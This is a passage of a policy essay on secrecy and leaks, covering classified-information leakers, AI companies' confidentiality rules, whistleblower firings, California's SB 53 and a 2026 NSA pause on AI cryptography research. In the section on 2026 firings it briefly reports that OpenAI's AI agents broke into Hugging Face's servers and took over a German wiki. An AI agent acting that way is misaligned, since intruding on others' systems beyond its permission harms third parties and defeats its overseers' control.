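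More than five million Americans held clearances in 2013, and about 4.2 million did in 2015. The 67 offenders who began after 1989 average about 2.6 a year. Even if all of them had held clearances, which some did not, that would be one clearance holder in about 1.5 million each year. Many more people leak without being caught, so the true rate is certainly higher, but known disclosure on principle is extremely rare.

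One person can still expose a great deal, as Snowden did with several of the NSA's most closely guarded programs. This suggests a simpler link between excessive secrecy and leaks, one that doesn't depend on whether insiders respect the secrecy rules. If officials classify ten times as much as they need to, many more people need clearances to do their jobs, and each of them is another possible leaker. Large shared databases add to the danger. Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army private, could copy hundreds of thousands of diplomatic cables and war reports in 2010 because the military had given analysts at her level access to them. Keeping fewer secrets and sharing them with fewer people would lower this risk even if everyone's attitude stayed the same.

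### Leaks that officials tolerate

In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen argues that American officials have long condemned leaks but tolerated most of them because leaks are useful to the government. He therefore doesn't see leaks as a sign that the system is breaking down. Presidents and their staff also plant information in the press, and tolerating unauthorized leaks keeps the planted information believable. If the government punished every unauthorized leak, readers would know that the White House had planted any secret they saw in the newspaper, and they would discount it. Leaks also reassure Congress and the public that the executive branch can't hide everything, which makes them more willing to let it keep so many secrets.

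Pozen's account explains why prosecutions for leaks were so rare for so long. Herbig writes that the Obama administration prosecuted roughly a dozen people, more than all its predecessors since 1945 combined. If Pozen is right, the number of leaks depends less on how much employees respect classification markings than on how much leaking their superiors allow. Excessive classification would then also benefit senior officials by giving them more secrets to release when it suits them.

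The theory works best for senior policymakers, who talk to reporters as part of their jobs. Few reporters seek political stories from weapons physicists, and no administration benefits from a leaked bomb design. But tolerating leaks by senior officials may affect people below them. Kim's lawyers argued that conversations between officials and reporters often include secrets, and the prosecutor replied that this was no excuse. Kim was sentenced to 13 months in prison in 2014. The following year David Petraeus, a former CIA director who had given his biographer notebooks containing highly classified information, received probation and a fine. Levi's theory predicts that insiders will resent such unequal treatment, which could make an employee lose respect for the rules even without ever seeing a wrongly classified document.

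### The leaker's own judgment

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that insiders should act on such feelings. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that an official who thinks a secret program is wrong may have seen only part of it. Compartmentalization makes this likely, since the file that would justify the program may be in another office. Leakers also weren't elected to decide which secrets the country should keep. They may have grudges, political loyalties or ambitions that they don't admit, and if they stay anonymous, the public can't tell.

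The record gives Sagar some support. By the time Fuchs confessed, he had begun to doubt the Soviet policies he had spied for. The postwar depression that Hall feared did not happen. Snowden was right that at least one program was unlawful. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection of telephone records. But many of his documents concerned spying on foreign governments, which is the NSA's job, and being right about one program doesn't justify disclosing the others.

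Sagar thinks insiders are sometimes justified in breaking secrecy. He thinks judges and members of Congress supervise secrecy poorly because they usually know only what the executive branch tells them, so leaks are an imperfect but necessary check. He would accept a disclosure if it reveals a clear abuse of power, rests on strong evidence, does no disproportionate harm and goes no further than it must, and if the leaker is willing to be identified. Ellsberg comes close to meeting this standard. Fuchs and Hall fail it, as does Manning, who released far more than anyone could have read beforehand.

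Whether insiders think secrecy is legitimate may be a good predictor of who will leak, even if their judgment is a poor guide to what should be public. Sagar's argument is about what insiders ought to do, but a government that wants to prevent leaks has to deal with what they believe, even when they are mistaken.

### Remedies and how to test them

The Moynihan Commission thought the government could protect important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets. It proposed a law that would allow classification only for a demonstrable need, require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure, and end most secrecy after ten years unless an agency renewed it. Members of the commission introduced a bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but Congress did not pass it. The 1970 task force had wanted most technical secrets to expire within five years.

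The government has adopted parts of this advice. The number of officials who may make original classification decisions fell from 6,721 in 1987 to 1,661 in 2024. In 2017, these officials limited classification to ten years or less in 66 percent of their decisions, up from 30 percent a year earlier. But there is now some pressure for more secrecy outside the classification system. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reports a plan to let the defense secretary refuse requests for a broad range of sensitive but unclassified records.

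The people who review disputed classification markings are not very independent. The panel that hears final appeals consists of officials from the agencies that classify the information, and in 2017 the oversight office suggested adding a member of the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants to change incentives with financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and cash awards for employees whose challenges succeed.

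Protected complaint channels address a different problem, that of insiders who think a secret program is illegal. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general, and a 2012 presidential directive banned retaliation against those who used approved channels. The directive left out contractors such as Snowden, whom Congress protected only in 2018. Snowden also said he had learned from the case of Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained to his superiors, an inspector general and congressional staff before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act in 2010, and he later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. If insiders think that using official channels leads to prosecution, they may see leaking as safer.

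No one has shown that any of these measures reduces leaks, and the broad trends don't suggest a simple effect. Between 1987 and 2010, the year of Manning's disclosures, original classification fell by almost 90 percent. By 2013, the year of Snowden's, it had fallen by more than 95 percent. It reached its record low in 2016, yet agencies reported 120 possible criminal leaks to the Justice Department in 2017, compared with an average of 39 a year from 2009 to 2016. This increase doesn't prove that reducing secrecy is useless, because the new Trump administration was fighting with parts of its own bureaucracy and agencies may also have become quicker to report leaks.

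A government could test this by introducing the reforms in stages. It could give some offices, chosen by lot, automatic expiry dates or a trusted complaint channel a year or two before others, then compare security violations in the two groups. Major leaks are too rare to measure this way, but careless handling, formal complaints and successful challenges are common enough. The government could also survey the same employees anonymously about how many of the markings they see are justified. If offices with fewer needless secrets had fewer violations per document, and their employees trusted the markings more, the results would support both steps of Stewart's argument. If trust rose but violations stayed the same, the first step would be right and the second wrong.

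## Why AI company staff accept commercial secrecy

Researchers at the leading AI companies already work under secrecy rules, which their employers impose mainly to stay ahead of competitors. Few have openly broken these rules, though companies can impose only much weaker penalties than governments can. Staff who have rebelled have usually objected to limits on talking about danger, and rarely to keeping technical knowledge secret.

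### What the companies hide, and how

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how developers can better protect model weights and algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are the methods that make training cheaper or more effective. Weights are large files that a thief must copy from a computer, but a researcher can remember a training method and take it to a new job. Companies also withhold results, including those from tests of unreleased models.

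Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and company policies restrict which information they may open and how they handle it. SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, requires the largest developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, but lets them black out trade secrets in that description (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Many employees also own shares in their company, so they gain if it keeps its lead.

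Companies can also delay or block publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most language models, today.

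Some of the withheld work contained little that a competitor could copy. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back papers that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and papers that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. So the review seems to have protected Google's reputation as well as its methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described something similar there. He told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was appropriate.

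DeepMind has since become worse at keeping people. Nolan (2026) reports figures in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened the laboratory's appeal. Current and former staff also mentioned richer offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Those two companies took 39 percent of the people who left in the past year, and both keep the weights of their leading models secret, so many of those who left were probably not looking for a more open laboratory.

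### How the bargain differs from classification

| | AI company | State classification |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Employees who sign; a rival that works out the same method may use it | Clearance holders sign, but nuclear law and secrecy orders also bind people who signed nothing |
| Reward | Salary and shares | Salary, steady research funding, a sense of service |
| Penalty | Dismissal or a lawsuit; prosecution for outright theft | Loss of clearance and job; prison |
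| Duration | Six months for some papers, much longer for the most valuable methods | Often decades; the signer's duty lasts until an official ends it in writing |
| Freedom to leave | Staff can join a rival, sometimes after a paid wait | Staff can resign, but a weapons designer has no other lawful customer |

Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Weapons laboratories never offered comparable pay, so pay may explain more of staff's compliance with secrecy at AI companies than it did at Los Alamos or Livermore.

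The freedom to leave has limits too. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that kept some DeepMind staff from joining competitors for months. Some senior researchers had to spend a full year on paid leave. The wait protects secrets even if the researcher remembers everything, because methods go out of date quickly. After it ends, though, the researcher can do the same work for someone else.

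### OpenAI's exit agreements

The bargain looked less voluntary in May 2024, when the public learned what OpenAI asked of departing employees. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, wrote that it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

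These terms went well beyond protecting trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have stopped people from criticizing OpenAI even on the basis of public facts. Employees also received them after doing the work that earned the shares, so signing was weak evidence that they agreed with the terms.

OpenAI gave way within weeks. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it said it had never taken away anyone's earned shares and never would. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released former staff from the ban, except where the company had agreed not to criticize them in return. Executives had said they didn't know about the threat to people's shares, but Gizmodo noted that the leaked documents reportedly bore the signatures of Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other senior staff. Bullock and Arnold add that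 OpenAI's promise left the law unchanged, so another company could still propose the same terms.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked companies to allow criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

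The letter accepted most of the secrecy its signers worked under. It said that companies could protect trade secrets, that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate internal process if one existed. It disclosed no technical secrets. Its signers gave what Levi calls contingent consent, meaning they would keep the company's secrets if the company gave them a safe way to report danger.

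### Resignations and firings in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within about a week in February 2026. According to KFGO, one OpenAI researcher resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users, and explained her decision in the New York Times. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Later that year, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices. Curi reports that several current Anthropic employees endorsed his concerns, as Levi's theory would predict once one person has objected in public.

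A more serious dispute began on October 1, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang's account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers. She said she had opened an executive's e-mail by accident because of a technical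 error by the company, and had reported it within minutes.

OpenAI answered that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. It has not said publicly what they shared. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that the three had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI to explain.

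Without knowing what the messages contained, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or discouraged a warning. The dispute shows how hard it is to apply a secrecy rule to people whose job includes talking to outsiders. The researchers also wrote that the firings had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. If they are right, staff may handle OpenAI's secrets more carefully but tell the company less about its mistakes.

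### What California's law protects

SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees a legal right to break confidentiality. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, developers of the most advanced models may not forbid or punish certain disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

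The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps:

- Only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents may report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken, and it is unclear who they are.
- The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
- Contractors have no protection, though companies often use them for safety testing.
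- The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002 percent of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". An employee can also sue for damages.

The law also does not cover disclosures to journalists or private evaluators. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the same institute, said of the October firings that he knew of no law protecting what the researchers had allegedly done, and that there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A broader right would make it easier for a disgruntled employee to hand valuable methods to a competitor. But if officials lack the expertise to judge a warning, an employee may learn more by asking a private evaluator.

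California's law lets employees report secrets to officials without making them public, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would similarly protect reports to the government and cancel any contract waiving the right to make them. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups warned that a federal measure overriding state AI laws would threaten protections like California's.

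### How well company secrets hold

Methods leak most easily when people change jobs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Within a day of Shazeer's move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. The AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. Researchers who leave every document behind still know which approaches failed, which may save a new employer months of work. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much knowledge moves this way.

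Private conversations are even harder to police. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing on model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), but disappearing messages leave little to examine. The same article mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so companies also face ordinary spying.

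Companies disclose some things by choice, and they can't easily hide events that leave evidence on someone else's computers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access, which critics thought too little, and METR published a detailed report. But OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had also taken over a German wiki, and the public learned of it only when independent researchers found out.

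No leading model's weights are known to have been released in any of these cases. Commercial secrecy is also easier to maintain than classification, because a company that wants a six-month lead only has to keep rivals from catching up for six months. A government that wanted to keep the same method from another country for ten years would need much better protection against leaks through job changes and conversation.

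### Developers who publish their models

Developers who release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, never agreed to the secrecy of competitors such as OpenAI and aren't bound by their confidentiality agreements. In the 2019 dispute over GPT-2, people who released their own models argued either that withholding models was pointless or that the dangers made openness more necessary. Smaller companies also have a practical interest in openness. The head of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned that DeepMind's publication rules would stifle innovation.

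Barnett and Scher think the open release of highly capable models would greatly increase the danger from malicious users, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, are easier to attack with than to defend against. This objection is stronger than it was in 2019, when the main worry about GPT-2 was fake text. But it supports persuading or restraining the developers who publish. More discipline among the staff of secretive companies would not affect those developers.

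### Whether the habit would carry over to state secrecy

A researcher can accept secrecy that protects an employer's profits and still refuse secrecy that a government asks for on safety grounds. The employer's reason is easy to check, since a rival would obviously copy a better training method, and a researcher with shares benefits from hiding it. A government may ask the researcher to believe in a danger it can't fully describe and to stay silent for decades. The researcher may also dislike what the government would do with the work. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind was struggling to contain "an employee revolt over its defense work", although its staff already worked under strict publication rules.

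Another researcher may think preventing a catastrophe is a good reason for secrecy and profit a poor one. The signers of the 2024 letter argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and wanted to be able to take their concerns to regulators. Someone with these views might be more willing to give up publishing for a public agency than for a company's shareholders, if the agency seemed honest and competent.

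The best reason to expect the habit to carry over is that many staff have never worked without it. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. At those rates, at least 49 percent of these staff at OpenAI and 60 percent at Anthropic would have joined within the past year. They joined companies that were already secretive, much as later weapons designers joined laboratories where the work had always been classified. They are used to asking before they publish and to seeing only some of the company's files. The experiments on rationalization also suggest that people object less to a restriction once it is definitely in place.

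But much of what makes company secrecy tolerable would disappear under classification. Staff could no longer expect to publish after a short delay, and they could not escape the rules by joining a rival if the rules covered every company. AI company staff also have more power to object than most weapons scientists had. Curi reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticized, and that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. More than 1,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition on the pace of AI development.

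If their work were classified, AI company staff would probably adapt to the routines more easily than they would accept the secrecy. Staff who already secure model weights and submit papers for company review would need little training, and those who kept their jobs and shares at a private contractor might notice only modest changes at first. If classification left staff with no one they were allowed to tell about a danger, resistance would be most likely from those who keep company secrets on the understanding that they can report dangers to someone outside.

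## Whether AI researchers would accept secrecy ordered by a government

Governments could extend secrecy to AI research through a classification law like the one for nuclear weapons, official review of papers, or an international ban on some research. In the autumn of 2026, the US National Security Agency took a less formal approach and asked leading AI companies to stop using AI to search for weaknesses in encryption. Three of them reportedly stopped.

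### What the proposals need from researchers

A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher treat as a precedent, would make a dangerous training method secret from the moment someone devised it, whether at OpenAI, at a university or at home. As with nuclear information, officials would depend on researchers to report dangerous results that they might then never be able to publish. The nuclear category has fairly clear limits because it covers particular weapons and materials. But the same improvement in AI training might help a model both design drugs and break codes, so it would be hard to define dangerous research without missing a lot of it or including much of computer science.

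American courts have never settled whether the government can make a private person's ideas secret in this way, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case before an appeals court ruled. To stop an AI researcher from publishing, the government would have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint, which is hard if a result is dangerous only when combined with other work. Developers could also cite Peter Junger's victory in 2000, when an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A court might treat model weights differently, since nobody can read them as an explanation.

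The government could avoid most of these problems by hiring the companies. The 2009 executive order already lets officials classify information that someone produces for the government, so a contract could bring a company's research into the ordinary system of clearances and signed agreements. The company would have to agree first, and then the employees it couldn't easily replace would have to agree too.

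Voluntary review of papers, which cryptographers tried in 1981, raises few constitutional problems, but authors can ignore it. Compulsory review for authors who have signed no secrecy agreement would resemble the export licensing that a Ninth Circuit panel rejected in Daniel Bernstein's case, unless officials had firm deadlines and authors could go to court. Either kind of review would miss much of what AI companies know, because the companies already keep their most valuable methods out of journals.

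The international agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would ban some research. It relies partly on whistleblowers, so researchers would have to inform on colleagues, in some countries at great personal risk. In the United States, a treaty can't override the First Amendment. Courts there would probably be more willing to uphold a ban on training very large models than a ban on discussing how to train them, because they usually give the government more freedom to regulate conduct than speech.

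### The cryptography findings and the pause

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the current dispute to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The administration asked them to pause.

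*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to one of them, Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. Google's nearly stopped in November. The story gives no date for OpenAI. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

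The secret held for months and then came out within a week. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information was the first to report, on November 30, that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. The same day, Anthropic published an unrelated attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new "post-quantum" standards. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break today's public-key encryption. The attack would need a quantum computer far larger than anyone can build. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) reports that researchers had discussed the work at a closed meeting at MIT in November, and that a cryptic post by an Anthropic researcher then fed rumors that the company had broken encryption.

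On December 2 the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), mentioned discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day, while the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

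The two companies confirmed the findings, but not the pause, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

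On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The NSA had shared these ideas with the companies, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. On December 8 Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called the NSA's legal authority unclear and reported that academics would also lose access to AI tools for encryption research.

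The companies have kept their methods secret more successfully than the general nature of the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred that someone had found an attack that runs on ordinary computers and weakens 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key encryption. He based this on which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out, and on the fact that the agency credited AI companies and mentioned no leap in quantum computing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he trusted, with the warning that cryptographers call a cipher "broken" more readily than other people do. If Valsorda is right, the government revealed part of the secret by telling people how to protect themselves. A foreign laboratory would know which kind of encryption to study,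 though it would still have to find the attack.

### Executives agreed, but did researchers?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has endorsed government control most clearly. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that who sees what, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". The companies were more guarded in their joint statement, supporting the NSA's call for new encryption and describing close cooperation, but also arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

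Executives have reasons to cooperate whatever they think of the pause. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that defied the agency over cryptography might expect trouble with its next release. The structural view explains this kind of compliance well, so Altman's praise for the policy is weak evidence of buy-in.

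There is even less evidence about the researchers. Reuters' two sources said the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. Officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to see it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve important research for Americans. A clearance rule need not exclude foreigners, since the wartime bomb project gave access to many foreign-born physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. But a cryptographer in London or Zurich would have to trust a foreign government to decide fairly whether to grant access.

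If all three companies have stopped the same research, staff can't escape the pause by joining a competitor. A cryptographer could go to a university, but under the proposed limits they might not have a model capable of the work. In the 1970s Martin Hellman needed only an ordinary computer and a journal to publish in. If the most powerful attacks now require models that a few companies control, cryptographers depend on those companies somewhat like weapons designers depended on the government for plutonium. Foreign models and models that anyone can download would weaken this dependence as they improve.

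Silence among academics is also hard to interpret. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are "sworn to secrecy" and risk losing access to the most important event of their careers if they speak. Others may be silent because they know nothing. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, received a briefing, and its chief executive said publicly that the matter was serious but he couldn't yet give all the details. He may have agreed with the secrecy or just wanted to keep being briefed.

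Resignations would be better evidence than statements. The companies could compare the rates at which cryptographers and other researchers left after the pause began, and ask those who left, in confidence, whether the pause had influenced them. A higher rate among cryptographers would suggest that executives had agreed to something their staff had not, although generous outside offers could also explain it.

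### Danger, openness and trust

Researchers seem to accept temporary secrecy about dangerous flaws, but not slowing down research itself. The mathematician Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, cryptographers and security agencies. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people who find a dangerous flaw should disclose it carefully, to allow time for repairs. But she distinguishes this from "slowing down scientific discovery itself", because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction doesn't depend on it.

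Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicts that the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese AI is only 90 days behind American AI. That delay would be almost two-thirds of the lead if Chinese laboratories are working on the same problem and their general progress carries over to code-breaking. The source may also have wanted the pause to end.

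Intelligence officials fear instead that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. A pause would leave less to steal if theft is China's quickest route to an attack, but it would mainly delay defenders if Chinese researchers would find the attack themselves within months. No public evidence settles which is true, and researchers' view of the pause probably depends more on which they believe than on whether they think the weaknesses are dangerous.

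The openness norm causes less conflict here than it did in 1977. Cryptographers still hold that a cipher earns trust by surviving attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI repeat this in their statement. But security researchers are used to delaying publication while someone fixes a flaw, and AI company staff are used to confidentiality. Anthropic published its impractical lattice attack while withholding the findings that affect encryption now in use. Researchers can reconcile withholding some findings with their principles more easily than a ban on looking for flaws.

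The NSA's reputation is a bigger obstacle. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community sees the agency as a "malicious actor", though he concedes it has been the most useful source of technical information in this episode. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026) cites the Clipper chip and the weakened Dual EC standard as part of the history behind the dispute. Distrust extends beyond the NSA to the administration. In June, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

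Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, it could have used them against foreign targets while Americans relied on the same encryption. But the agency has now urged everyone to adopt encryption without these weaknesses, which would eventually end any such advantage. This is some evidence that the agency has acted in good faith, at least since December 2.

### How the terms differ from voluntary review

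The table compares the plan of 1981, as Wallerstein describes it, with the restrictions of 2026.

| | Voluntary review, 1981 | Pause, 2026 | Rules under discussion, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Publication | The research itself | Who may do the research, what customers may attempt, who sees findings first |
| Who can refuse | Any author or journal | The company; its staff can only resign | Unclear |
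| Reasons given | The NSA explains its requests as far as it can | Private talks with companies, then a public warning without details | Not public |
| Time limit | Prompt reply to the author | None announced | None announced |
| Appeal | To a five-member committee | None known | None known |

Under the 1981 plan, cryptographers kept working while the NSA read their papers, and each could decide whether to take its advice. Researchers give up much more under the pause, and executives accepted it on behalf of everyone they employ. The high rate of cooperation with the 1981 plan is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers would accept now.

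The old plan for cryptography would also be hard to transfer to AI in general. Wallerstein thought it suited cryptography because the field was small, the NSA understood its papers, and few of them caused a problem. AI-powered code-breaking still partly fits this description, since a few companies have the strongest models. AI research as a whole has far more authors, and no agency could easily predict the consequences of each paper.

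### Terms that might win researchers' agreement

History gives some support to the idea that researchers accept secrecy more readily when its scope is narrow. Physicists' protests against nuclear secrecy faded as the Atomic Energy Commission opened basic research, though the Soviet bomb and the loyalty investigations came in the same years and may also have played a part. In June 2026, security experts protesting a ban on Anthropic's most advanced models asked for narrowly tailored restrictions that left defenders with the tools they needed, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. Goldwasser already accepts something close to a rule confined to working attacks on encryption in current use, but limits on every customer who wants to test a cipher would go well beyond that. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash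 over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security.

Evidence also supports giving reasons, including Tom Tyler's surveys and Admiral Inman's story of the Berkeley professors who began to discuss compromises once they supposed he was telling the truth. But a full explanation may reveal the attack. Officials could brief a few people whom researchers trust, as they did for the National Research Council's committee in the 1990s. One suggestion in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) is to share classified information about clear risks with particular university officials. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and then allowed to talk. Researchers might trust the people briefed more than they trust the NSA, but nobody has tested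 whether that trust would be enough for them to stop their own research.

The best evidence that an end date makes researchers more willing to accept secrecy comes from the physicists who withheld papers in 1940, expecting to publish them later with the original dates. They were also facing a war, so the promise of publication doesn't fully explain why they agreed. In cryptography, officials could set the secrecy to end when the weak encryption has been replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Other organizations will take longer, and messages that a spy has already recorded will remain readable afterwards, so officials would always have a reason to extend the secrecy.

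Regular renewal may not prevent this. Patent secrecy orders need yearly renewal in peacetime, yet 6,471 were in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. At the recent rate of about 135 new orders a year, that many would take about 48 years to accumulate, so unless the government issued far more in the past, it must have renewed many of them for decades. A fixed end date that only an outside body could extend would arguably be a more credible promise.

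An independent appeal would probably make secrecy seem fairer, but there is less reason to think it would make researchers more likely to comply. Walters and Bolger found a much weaker link between legitimacy and compliance than between fair treatment and legitimacy. The 1981 appeal committee offers little evidence, because the NSA and researchers settled the early disputes by agreement. An appeal would still help correct mistakes. Foreign researchers may need it most, since they could lose access to their own work and have no vote in the country that restricted it.

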